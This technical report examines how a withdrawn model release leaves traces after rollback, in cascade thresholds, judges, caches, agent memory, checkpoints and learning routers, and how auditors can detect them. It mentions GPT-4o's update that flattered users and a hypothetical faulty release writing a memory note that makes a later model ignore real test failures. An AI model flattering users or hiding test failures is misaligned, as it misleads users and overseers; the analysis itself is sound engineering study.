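The operator wants at least 90% of accepted answers to be correct. With version 1, a threshold of 0.75 achieves this by accepting the top group and sending the other 400 requests to the expensive model. When version 2 goes live, the operator raises the threshold to 0.90 to get the same split. The operator later rolls back version 2 because of another fault but leaves the threshold at 0.90. Version 1's scores never exceed 0.80, so all 1,000 requests now go to the expensive model. If a cheap call costs 1 unit and an expensive call costs 20, the average cost per request rises from 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 to 1 + 20 = 21.

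The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose version 2 is the older version and version 1 is the faulty release, so the rollback leaves version 2 running with a threshold of 0.75. The cascade then accepts 800 answers instead of 600, and 90 of them are wrong instead of 30. The average cost falls from 9 to 5, so a spending dashboard would show an improvement.

The mismatch ends with the rollback unless the operator adjusted the threshold for the new release. In that case, it lasts until someone changes the threshold back, because a fixed cascade does not learn from further traffic.

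### Making scores comparable

Calibration adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. T is chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. In the example above, perfect calibration would turn both versions' scores into 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, and a threshold of 0.90 would suit both.

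They prove that

share of accepted answers that are correct ≥ τ − ε / q

where τ is the threshold, ε is the average calibration error and q is the share of requests the cascade accepts. With τ at 0.90, ε at 0.03 and q at 0.6, at least 85% of accepted answers are correct. If version 1 came back but ran with version 2's temperature, ε might rise to 0.12, and with the same q the guarantee would fall to 70%.

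Calibration doesn't remove the problem, but it makes the state to restore smaller and easier to identify. Zhang and colleagues write that replacing either model means refitting its temperature and recomputing the related statistics. One that is easy to overlook is the large model's accuracy on the calibration questions, which they use as the confidence threshold, so rolling back the large model can mean resetting the threshold too. If a faulty release lowered that accuracy from 90% to 70% and the operator recalibrated while it was live, the cascade would still accept answers at 70% confidence after the large model had recovered. Their method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, as in multiple-choice questions, which most chat products don't have.

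In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) measured how an outdated threshold affects errors. Their system uses a threshold to choose a set of candidate answers, which is meant to omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. After they replaced the model with a weaker one, the set omitted the correct answer 16.4% of the time with a threshold fitted to the old model's scores, compared with 9.9% with a threshold fitted to the new model's scores on 100 fresh questions. A rollback normally replaces a worse model with a better one, so an outdated threshold would probably have the opposite effect and give users more candidates than they need.

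A change of prompt can have the same effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answers only if its score passes a threshold, which should keep its error rate below 10%. With a new prompt that asked for reasoning and the same threshold, the error rate was 20.3%. Refitting the threshold brought it down to 6.7%. Switching to more formal wording did no harm. An operator who writes a new prompt for a release therefore has to withdraw the prompt along with the model, or recheck the threshold.

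Sometimes no threshold works well. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares cascades for scoring educational assessments. Claude Haiku's confidence scores took 13 distinct values, and its cascade lost no detectable accuracy. Gemini Lite's took only three, all close to 1.0, and its cascade lost the most. With so few values, a small change in the threshold either has no effect or reroutes many requests at once.

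### When the judge changes

Some cascades use another language model to grade each answer, and operators also replace and roll back these judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept the prompts fixed and changed only the judge's version. Qwen 3.6 gave research proposals higher scores than Qwen 3.5 did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and a new threshold can correct most of such a shift. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so any threshold would accept or reject that 93% together, and recalibration cannot restore the lost distinctions between them.

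Rolling back the judge would recover the distinctions, as long as the operator also restores the threshold that went with it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial calls are enough to tell a simple shift from a collapse. The trial has to use the kind of material the product handles, because the same Mistral version still discriminated well when grading code reviews.

When a judge is withdrawn, an adaptive router that learned from its grades still keeps them in the record of every model the judge graded. Rolling back one judge can therefore leave errors in the router's estimates for the whole pool of models.

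### Small models that learn from a large one

In some cascades, the smaller models train on the largest model's answers while the product is running. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one that classifies texts such as film reviews. Its three levels are logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), BERT (a language model with 110 million parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At first every text goes to GPT-3.5. The cascade adds GPT-3.5's label to a training set as the correct answer, and trains the two smaller models to imitate it. Each smaller model is paired with a small network that learns to predict when that model will disagree with GPT-3.5. If the network predicts disagreement, the cascade passes the text to the next level.

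GPT-3.5 labelled all of the first 160 film reviews, but its share had fallen to about 30% by the time the cascade had processed 4,000. In a test on hate speech, the smaller models were handling more than 90% of posts after about 5,000. The cascade's accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-3.5 alone.

Nie and colleagues tested changes in the texts, such as putting all the comedy reviews last, and average accuracy moved by at most about half a percentage point. They didn't change the large model partway through, but we can work out from the algorithm what a rollback would do.

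Suppose a faulty release of the large model labels 500 sarcastic reviews as positive before the operator withdraws it. The smaller models have learned to do the same. The networks beside them have learned that small and large models agree about sarcastic reviews, so the cascade rarely sends one to the restored model. If one review in twenty is sarcastic and the cascade passes on 5% of those, then 25 sarcastic reviews out of every 10,000 reach the large model. At that rate, the cascade needs 200,000 reviews to collect as many correct labels as wrong ones. In practice, it should pass on more sarcastic reviews as the networks detect the new disagreements. The algorithm also sends some texts straight to the large model at random, but less and less often over time.

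This resembles the trap in which a bandit router stops trying a restored model, but here users also keep getting the withdrawn model's mistakes. Sending more traffic to the restored model would supply better labels, but the smaller models would keep repeating those mistakes until they had trained on enough of the new labels.

*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a strong model, when it solves a problem, also writes a strategy for solving similar ones. The system saves the strategy as text with the question. When a similar question arrives, it adds the most relevant strategies to a weak model's prompt. This reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48%.

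If a faulty release wrote some of the strategies, the restored strong model may get few chances to replace them. Wu and colleagues prove that, with the threshold unchanged, strategies lower the error rate among accepted answers. The proof assumes that strategies lead to more answers passing the threshold and fewer of those answers being wrong. Faulty strategies could raise both the weak model's confidence and its errors. For example, if 100 answers passed before with 5 wrong, and 150 pass now with 30 wrong, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. The extra 50 requests no longer reach the strong model, so it writes no new strategies for them.

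Still, stored text is easier to remove than the effects of training. An operator could delete every strategy that the faulty release wrote if each entry recorded which model version wrote it. In the published design, however, an entry contains only a question and a strategy.

Another precaution is to filter the large model's outputs before training on them. *Routing Stability in Co-Evolving Machine Learning and Language Model Decision Systems* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, describes a system that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong and retrains the cheaper model only on outputs for which that estimate is low. This would help with a faulty release only if the filter caught that release's mistakes.

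### Stored answers

*MemBoost* (2026) explains that a semantic cache saves questions with their answers and reuses an answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to a saved one. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a semantic cache for coding assistants. A small local model turns each question into a list of numbers, and if that list is similar enough to a stored one, the user gets the stored answer without a call to a cloud model.

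Rolling back a cloud model has no effect on these answers, because no cloud model runs when the cache returns them. They disappear only when someone deletes them or they expire. The cache in *Local-Splitter* has an adjustable expiry time. If an operator set it to 24 hours, an answer stored a minute before the rollback could still reach users almost a day later.

*FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) shows what a cache has to record to avoid reusing a withdrawn model's answers. The system answers questions about companies' financial filings. With each answer, it stores the versions of the documents used, fingerprints of the evidence and any tool results, the model's identity and the settings that controlled its output. It reuses an answer only if all of these match the current request. Over 2,230 requests, this avoided 53% of model calls without returning any answer that conflicted with the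 current documents. In a smaller test of 208 requests with frequent document updates, a cache that relied on expiry times returned 46 outdated answers.

These tests updated documents, not the model, but the matching rule would also work for a rollback. Once version 1 is back, version 2's answers no longer match, and version 1's old answers match again unless the cache has discarded them to save space. This works only if the recorded identity distinguishes the versions, because every stored answer still matches if they share a name.

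If a cache handles 53% of requests, and one in ten of the answers it returns came from the withdrawn version, leaving those answers in place means about 5% of all requests still get that version's output. Feedback on these answers can also distort the router's estimates. If a user complains about a stored reply and the product records the complaint under the model's name, not its version, the restored version's estimate falls because of a reply it didn't write.

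If the entries don't record a version, the operator can delete everything stored between the release and the rollback. This also deletes good answers from other models, which the operator then has to pay to produce again. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) measures the effect of deleting too much in agents that remember how they fixed failed requests to a database service. Remembering fixes saved 5 to 28% of tokens. When one rule about a table changed and the agents discarded everything they had stored about that table, their first-try success rate on its other rules fell to 0% for five of seven models. A version stamp on each remembered fix lets the agent discard only those that are out of date.

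### What agents remember

An agent's memory can contain preferences, summaries of past work, plans and instructions to itself. Suppose a faulty release is working on a company's code and writes the note "payment tests are unreliable, ignore failures". After the rollback, the restored model reads this note at the start of its next task and ignores a real failure. It would have reported the failure if it had been tested without the memory.

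Few systems can undo the effects a withdrawn model leaves behind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and records which operations each one covers.

| Operation | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 |
| Writing memories | 200 |
| Auditing how they were used | 88 |
| Forgetting them | 66 |
| Rolling them back | 27 |

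None of the 435 gives a success rate for recovery from corrupted memory or the resources it requires. The counts don't represent the whole field, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low figure is probably not due to an inadequate search. If anything, 27 is too high, because it combines systems that restore a stored fact, systems that reverse a half-finished task, and systems that undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind even rarer.

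Deleting a bad memory often fails because the agent may have already copied it into a summary, used it to write a reusable skill, or trained on it. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place, and a model's weights have no separate entry to delete. Some systems instead gradually lower the priority of old memories, but a low-priority memory can still come up in response to the right question. To find every copy, the agent would have to record the sources of each memory and the decisions that relied on it.

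*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a migration of the memory. It advises operators to test the new model with the existing memory, rebuild the search index completely, and keep a protected copy of the original sources. The same steps make sense for a rollback. Rebuilding the index matters most if the operator has rolled back the embedding model, because embeddings from two versions may not be comparable. A semantic cache has the same weakness because it also relies on comparing embeddings.

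An agent's stored skills can be tested one at a time. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) considers agents that click on parts of a screen, and defines a skill's value for a model as

success rate with the skill − success rate without it

If a restored model clicks correctly 70% of the time on its own and 64% with a skill that the withdrawn model used, the operator should suspend the skill. A full test takes many calls because the restored model has to gather its own evidence from the screen. A shorter test gives it the evidence that the withdrawn model saved, and needs only one call per task. But the two models might have gathered different evidence, so a good result on the shorter test doesn't establish that the skill helps.

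### Checkpoints from different times

Many agent programs save checkpoints so that an operator can return a task to an earlier point. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such systems and found that they save different things. LangGraph saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the files the agent is editing. Hermes saves the files, but removes only the latest turn of the conversation when it restores them. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B copies a whole virtual machine, including its running programs.

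A restored agent can therefore combine parts from different times. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps its record of a successful check while the checked file goes back to an earlier, unchecked version. Both are faithful copies, but the record and that version of the file never existed together. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as sent emails and payments. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, add that restoring a conversation's transcript may not restore the serving software's cache of earlier computation.

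Rolling back a model and restoring a checkpoint are separate operations. If an operator rolls back only the model, a task that began under the faulty release continues with that release's messages and plans. Ganz and colleagues' results suggest that these can make the restored model perform worse. If the operator restores only the checkpoint, the faulty release repeats the work.

Restoring both the earlier model version and the agent's checkpoint works best when the checkpoint predates the faulty release. LangGraph reruns every step after the checkpoint, including model calls, so the restored version would redo the faulty release's work. If the checkpoint is later, the steps before it stay as the faulty release left them. CrewAI, another system in the study, likewise doesn't repeat tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete, whichever version completed them. The router usually runs outside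 the agent, and then the checkpoint doesn't include its estimates. A task restored to Monday's state may therefore go to the model that the router ranks highest on Thursday.

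## What do deployed products show?

No company appears to have published its router's state from before and after a model rollback, so deployed products give only indirect evidence of carry-over. The best-documented cases come from ChatGPT, where OpenAI rolled back a model in April 2025 and began withdrawing a router that December.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as a group of models with a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions and a reasoning model that works through harder ones at length before answering. The router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

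OpenAI writes that the router is "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. For example, if someone gets a quick answer and then asks the reasoning model the same question, the router probably chose wrongly the first time. The card doesn't specify whether each signal changes the router directly or engineers retrain it and release new versions. If they release new versions, OpenAI would have an earlier router to go back to.

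Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that after GPT-5 launched, users missed the older models, developers complained of worse performance, and many people blamed the router. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. Five days after the launch, it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and put GPT-4o back in the menu for paid users. The AI news site The Decoder noticed that ChatGPT had also begun to show which model wrote an answer when the user hovered over a button. Without that label, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a model has become worse or the router has picked a different one.

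Some engineers thought routing made systems easier to maintain. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models can be upgraded one piece at a time without disrupting the rest. Upgrading one model does leave the other models' weights unchanged, but it changes the feedback received by a router that learns from users' reactions.

OpenAI soon made such upgrades. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5.1 arrived on November 12, with a fast model that could do light reasoning on tougher questions. A router trained on the old fast model's failures might have kept sending questions to the slower model even when the new fast model could handle them. OpenAI said GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to route each query, but didn't mention retraining or resetting the router.

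### Why OpenAI withdrew it

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on a WIRED report, gives figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Shortly after GPT-5's launch, the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers. The launch also changed the models and the menu, so the router may not account for the whole rise. The figures are shares of users, so they don't measure what share of requests went to the reasoning models.

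On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, by default, but could still choose reasoning themselves. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. OpenAI said feedback indicated that these users preferred the standard chat. If the source is right, daily user numbers influenced which model answered them, much as user approval can in a learning router.

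Paying users kept automatic switching to reasoning for another nine months. OpenAI made it less prominent in March 2026 by moving it into a settings panel, then retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on September 14. In October, GPT-6 Sol became the chat model for paying users and GPT-6 Luna the one for Free and Go users. Paying users choose how much reasoning they want from a menu, and GPT-6 can start its answer while it is still thinking. This is close to the plan in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI said it hoped to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model.

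### When a safety behaviour depends on routing

OpenAI had also used the router to detect acute distress in conversations and send those parts to reasoning models. The quality of the replies depended on that detection as well as on the models. An operator who removed such a router could lose this behaviour without changing any model, the reverse of a component rollback.

The Decoder reports that the December change removed this protection. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks than its predecessors, so the default model could handle these conversations.

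Judging by the release notes, free users lost less than this implies. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognize distress and respond to it better. OpenAI judged that the model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and began routing them to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. So by December, the fast model already had most of the behaviour. Routing for distress may also have continued, since the December notice mentions only switching for reasoning. When OpenAI retired the feature for Plus and Pro users, it stated that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but did not say which conversations or models this covers.

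Moving a behaviour from the router into a model creates a new problem for rollbacks. Suppose in late October OpenAI had found an unrelated fault in GPT-5 Instant and restored the September version, but left the router alone. The router would have kept sending distressed users to the fast model, which now lacked the October training. Their replies could have been worse than in September, when the router sent them to a reasoning model, even though both models were the September versions. This could happen with a fixed routing rule, because the rule would have been written for a release no longer running.

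In its reply about benchmarks, OpenAI compares models, but the effect of removing a router also depends on where the router had been sending requests. For example, on a set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the first GPT-5 reasoning model gave a safe response 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%. If a router had sent all these prompts to the reasoning model, removing it and using only the fast model would have raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0.5% to 6.6%. If it had sent only 7% of them to the reasoning model, the rate would have risen from 6.2% to 6.6%. The card gives results for each model but not the router's choices on these prompts.

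Comparing ChatGPT before and after December 11 wouldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same day. Any difference could have come from the new models, the missing router or both.

### What OpenAI restored in April 2025

When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, it changed both the model and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. According to OpenAI, the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

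The GPT-5 card adds that OpenAI "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production". The restored model therefore ran with different instructions than before the update, so users did not get exactly the earlier system back. The adjustment was deliberate and probably helpful, but it makes the rollback harder to study, since a change in behaviour could come from the older weights or from the new instructions.

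Settings outside the model can also cause a fault by themselves. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings and unintentionally did the same at a third setting, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4, so for 25 days people who chose Extended got less thinking than before. Restoring earlier model weights would not have corrected the setting.

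No published evidence suggests that a router was learning from users' ratings of GPT-4o that April, or that one carried anything over from the flattering update. OpenAI didn't announce a router for ChatGPT until August, though William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out to Goldman that outsiders can't rule out routing in earlier versions.

The update's effects are more likely to have lasted in saved memories. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and read them in later conversations. The April 25 release notes list a change to when GPT-4o saved memories, so the withdrawn version may have stored different things from the version before it. For example, a note that a user was about to launch a brilliant business could have led the restored version to treat a weak plan as sound. OpenAI found that memory makes flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Unfinished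 conversations also contained the withdrawn version's replies.

The ratings from April 25 to 29 may also have outlasted the rollback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI explained that the update had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a later training run used those ratings in the ordinary way, it would have rewarded some of the flattery that OpenAI had just withdrawn.

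Neither of OpenAI's two statements about the rollback mentions checking, deleting or excluding any of this material. OpenAI may still have done so, since the statements were written for the public and focus on training and testing. Since October 2025, OpenAI has let some subscribers view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories, but each subscriber has to restore their own and would first have to suspect that a memory was wrong.

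### LiteLLM stops tying conversations to one model

In 2026 LiteLLM turned off session affinity, its form of session assignment, by default. Lo explains in *Auto Router v1.97* that the feature had been making answers worse without saving money.

Session affinity, which keeps a conversation on the same model, was meant to save money by preserving the provider's cache of the conversation so far. But it also kept some conversations on a model that the router had chosen for an easy opening message. LiteLLM examined 4,684 cases in which a conversation switched back to a model it had used before. The cache was still usable in 97.4% of cases when caches lasted five minutes and in 99.3% when they lasted an hour, so conversations could usually switch models and still use the cache when they returned.

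The feature had also compensated for a weakness in the router, which used only the latest message. If a user asked for a plan to redesign part of a program and then wrote "Yes, go ahead", the router could misclassify the second message as a simple request. The new version also gives the router's classifier up to three earlier turns. On 36 follow-up messages that made sense only in context, the classifier's agreement with a reference answer rose from 14% to 78%.

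This test rather favours the new design. The reference answers assume that a short reply is as hard as the work it approves, and Lo acknowledges that the extra context produces this behaviour. LiteLLM didn't run the models the classifier picked, so the test measured its choices and not the quality of the answers. On one set of short replies, the estimated cost rose from $2.87 to $6.49 per 1,000 requests because more requests went to expensive models.

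LiteLLM made the change for other reasons, but it also shortens one kind of carry-over. With session affinity off, the router chooses a model again for each message, so a conversation that moved to model B during a faulty release of model A can return to A with its next message. Whether it does depends on the router's other state, including the newer assignments for each difficulty tier.

Upgrading LiteLLM switched off session affinity for any operator whose settings file didn't mention it. Going back to the older version to fix something else would switch it on again. Two copies of a product can therefore have identical models and settings files but treat conversations differently.

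### Ramp's router returns to a recovered model

Ramp, a financial technology company, runs a router for its own products and staff. Ramp reports that it has used the router for three years, on more than 2.75 trillion tokens a month, and cut its AI costs by about 30%. ZenML's *Cost-Efficient LLM Routing with Online Learning and Thompson Sampling*, a summary by another company, describes how the router works. (It puts the traffic at trillions of tokens a day, whereas Ramp's own figure comes to about 90 billion.)

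For each model, the router estimates two things from live traffic. One is the failure rate, f, which it updates after each request as a moving average that gives recent results more weight. It leaves out errors that the caller made, such as an invalid request. The other is the usual response time and how much it varies, which the router stores as running totals in Redis. It uses Thompson sampling on the response times to draw a plausible chance, L, that an answer will miss its deadline. The chance of a bad outcome is then

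f + (1 − f) · L

If a model fails on 2% of requests and is late on 5% of the rest, 6.9% of its requests fail or are late. The router ranks models by a combination of this rate and their price, and tries the next one if the first fails.

Ramp first used the router for a task with a six-second deadline. Soon afterward, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite began rejecting many requests because of rate limits. The router moved traffic to GPT 5.4 Nano, then moved it back after Gemini recovered. During the fault, it chose a half-price version of GPT 5.4 Nano over the standard version, which was about as fast at the time. The slowest 5% of each version's responses took more than 6.2 seconds, so both versions missed the deadline at least 5% of the time, although ZenML describes them as well within it.

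This is a second report, after eBay's, of traffic returning to a restored option in a working service. The moving average helps explain why. Suppose each new result counts for 10% of the average and Gemini's estimated failure rate has reached 30%. After 17 successful requests in a row, the estimate falls to 5%. A large service could collect 17 results in seconds if some requests still reached Gemini. A few would, because the router tries other models when one fails. ZenML doesn't report how many requests Gemini received during the fault, how long traffic took to return, or whether Gemini regained its full share.

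The case also provides little evidence about a release that gives bad answers. Ramp writes that its router adjusts when price or quality shifts, but ZenML describes the router as tracking only failures and response times. Like Zeph's success and failure counts, that record would not show that a release answered promptly but badly.

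## Can an auditor see what a router has learned?

A router keeps its estimates in a database or a file, so an auditor with access can usually read them. To find out which results produced the estimates and how much the estimates change what users get, the auditor also needs records of the router's individual choices and an older copy of the state to compare with the current one.

### Reading the estimates

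LiteLLM's adaptive router provides a table of estimates with a row for each model and request type. The table's count of observations leaves out the prior, so an auditor can tell when an estimate, such as the 0.95 for "smart" in the sample output, doesn't come from experience. To check a single reply, the auditor can read the response header that names the model.

The table does not record which release produced the evidence, when it was collected or what kind of feedback it came from. In the earlier example of two versions that shared a name, the row would show 0.775 and 200 observations, as it would for a model that had always succeeded 77.5% of the time.

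An auditor who saves the table regularly can recover some of this history. If a copy from just before the release shows 0.90 from 150 observations, subtraction gives 20 successes in the next 50, a rate of 40%. This works only if the router adds up results without decay, as LiteLLM's documentation describes, and someone saved the table at the right time.

The auditor also needs to know what counts as a success. LiteLLM's text patterns for detecting feedback work best in English, so the estimates may mostly reflect the reactions of English-speaking users.

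An auditor may also need to read several states for one product. vLLM's *Define distributed Router Learning state semantics* (2026), an open design task for vLLM Semantic Router, describes the learned state as local to one running copy of the router. If a product runs four copies, one may have demoted model A while the other three still rank it highly. One of the task's open questions is how a copy should recover useful state after a restart.

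### Records of individual choices

A log that records each request separately preserves the order of events, which running totals lose. In January, vLLM (2026) introduced Router Replay, which records the time of each request, the routing rule that matched, the signals that triggered the rule, the model chosen and whether the answer came from a cache. By default, it leaves out the text of requests and answers and keeps only 200 records in memory for each rule, which cover 20 seconds if the rule handles ten requests a second. An operator can keep records for longer in a database such as PostgreSQL.

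None of the listed fields gives the model's exact version or the probability with which the router chose it. When vLLM (2026) announced version 0.3 of the router in June, it said operators must be able to answer questions such as which version of the settings produced a given behaviour. But vLLM's *Add HaluGate-driven per-model per-domain reputation routing* (2026), a feature request from July 15, notes that Router Replay did not guarantee a lasting record of the model or settings version for every request. It proposes recording both to prevent "cross-version contamination", in which a bad release's failures count against the restored version. The project has since closed the feature request, but that doesn't establish that anyone built the feature.

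vLLM's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of making Router Replay able to reconstruct the state, the choice and the outcome. It also notes that the software now rejects its older bandit settings, so an auditor has to check which generation of the router a product runs.

### Estimating how another policy would have done

If the log has the right columns, an auditor can use it to estimate how a different routing policy would have performed, without running that policy. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, recommend recording four things for each choice: the description of the request x, the option chosen a, the reward r and the propensity p, which is the probability with which the system chose that option. The estimate for a new policy π is then

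(1/N) Σ r · π(a | x) / p

where the sum runs over all N rows of the log. This method is called inverse propensity estimation. If the router chose model A for only a fifth of certain requests, A's results make up a fifth of the log for those requests, so dividing by 0.2 gives each one five times the weight.

Suppose an operator has rolled back A and wants to know how the routing policy from before the bad release would perform on current requests. Requests 1 and 2 below are about billing, and requests 3 and 4 are about code.

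| Request | Model chosen | Logged propensity | Old policy's probability | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted rewards add up to 2.5, so the estimate for the old policy is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. The current policy's average reward is 0.75.

Four rows are far too few for a reliable estimate. If request 4 had succeeded, its weighted reward would have been 3 and the estimate 1.375, more than any policy could earn. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where N is the number of rows and ε is the smallest probability the system gives any option. If the router cuts that probability from 10% to 1%, the auditor needs ten times as many rows for the same accuracy.

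One log can be used to compare many policies, whereas an A/B test has to send live traffic to each policy it compares. Agarwal and colleagues say that evaluating a billion policies from a log takes no more data than running 21 A/B tests.

The auditor can also change the reward after the data is logged. If the log includes the answers, a safety reviewer can grade them and use the grades as the reward instead of user thanks, with the same propensities. The result estimates how often the old policy would have given unsafe advice. The rows for A must come from the restored version, though. If they include rows from the bad release, the estimate describes the old policy working with a model the operator has withdrawn.

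### Choices that leave no evidence

The method fails for a router that always picks the highest score, as UCB and LinUCB do. It gives the chosen model a propensity of 1 and every other model 0. Suppose such a router sends all billing questions to B after the rollback, whereas the old policy would have sent them all to A. The old policy's probability of choosing B is zero on these questions, so the formula estimates that policy's reward on them as zero, however good A is. The log contains no evidence about A's current billing answers, and a longer log from the same router wouldn't add any.

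Rows from before the release might fill the gap, but only if they record the model's version and users still ask similar questions.

Thompson sampling chooses at random, so its propensities usually lie between 0 and 1. The router doesn't need them to choose a model, so someone has to add code to calculate them. For example, the router could repeat its random draws 10,000 times and record how often each model wins. Calculating propensities doesn't help with a model that has almost no chance of winning. In the earlier example of a busy product, the restored model's draw won less than once in 500,000 requests, so the log would again contain almost nothing about it.

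An operator can guarantee some evidence about every model by sending a small share of requests to randomly chosen models. If the share is 3% and there are three models, each model gets at least 1% of every kind of request.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, train a router on logs in which only one model answered each request. They fill in the missing results with a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a prediction for each model and corrects it where the log has a real result:

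estimate = prediction + (result − prediction) / propensity

If the predicted quality is 0.7, the real result is 1 and the propensity is 0.25, the estimate for the chosen model is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.9. For the other models, the estimate for that request is the predicted quality. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many requests is accurate if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Tsiourvas and colleagues report that ignoring the old router's influence on the log made routing substantially worse.

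The method estimates the propensities from the log. This is harder with an adaptive router, which might send the same question to A 80% of the time on Monday and 20% on Thursday. Recording the propensity at the time of each choice avoids the problem.

They also assume that every model had some chance of receiving every kind of request, which rules out logs from a router that always picks the top-scoring model.

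### A service that could replay its own decisions

The Decision Service, a system Agarwal and colleagues built at Microsoft, kept the records an auditor would need. Among other tasks, it chose news stories for the MSN homepage. In a two-week trial, it raised clicks on one part of the page by more than 25% over the editors' ordering.

The service recorded each choice and its propensity at the time of the choice. On MSN, it then waited ten minutes before passing the result to the learner, even if the user clicked sooner. Without this wait, stories that attract quick clicks would have looked better than they were.

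To make decisions repeatable, the service seeded its random number generator with each request's key and recorded the ID of the policy it used. It also recorded the order in which the learner processed results and any resets of the learning rate. Engineers could use these records to rebuild each policy and repeat each decision offline. Agarwal and colleagues had not tested this with learning spread across several machines.

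The replay helped them find a fault that started with inherited state. They had initialized a model for MSN from another model whose training data covered too narrow a range, which triggered a bug that set the wrong limits on the new model's predictions. Such bugs are usually hard to trace because engineers treat learning software as a black box, but the replay let them quickly rule out the other components.

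Records of resets matter because a reset can look like a fault. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions*, written for a later service scheduled for retirement in October 2026, explains that performance can drop after a customer changes a setting because some settings reset the learned model. An auditor who didn't know about the reset could blame a new release for the drop.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured the damage from bad logs. With correct MSN data, their performance estimates during training were within 5% of performance on later data. They then introduced errors they had seen in practice.

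| Error in the log | Gap between estimated and later performance |
|---|---|
| Some results arrive early | 1.3 times |
| 20% of browsing histories replaced with default values | 1.2 times |
| User details missing when the system chooses | 2.4 times |
| 10% of choices overridden, with the original propensity kept | 3.0 times |
| The choice itself included in the request's description | 8.7 times |

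The override mistake could easily occur in routers that try another model after an error. If model A fails and model B answers, the log may show B with the propensity the router calculated for A.

### Comparing the current state with a snapshot

The most direct test for carry-over uses a snapshot of the routing state saved just before the bad release. The auditor runs the same prompts through the restored models, once with the current state and once with the snapshot, and compares the routing choices and answers.

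The auditor should turn learning off during the test, or the test prompts will change the router's state. Caches and agent memory should be off or identical in both runs. If the router discounts old evidence by the time since a model's last use, the auditor also has to set the router's clock back to the time of the snapshot. Otherwise the router will overestimate how long each model has gone unused and discount its evidence too heavily.

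Comparing the choices takes little compute because the router can score a prompt without calling any of the models in the pool. Suppose a LinUCB router picks different models under the two states for 170 of 1,000 prompts. The auditor needs two answers for each of those 170, or 340 in all, and none for the other 830, which go to the same restored model either way. If the models chosen under the current state give unsafe advice on 20 of the 170 prompts and those chosen under the snapshot do so on 8, carry-over adds 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts.

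For an agent, the auditor has to run whole tasks under each state, not single prompts.

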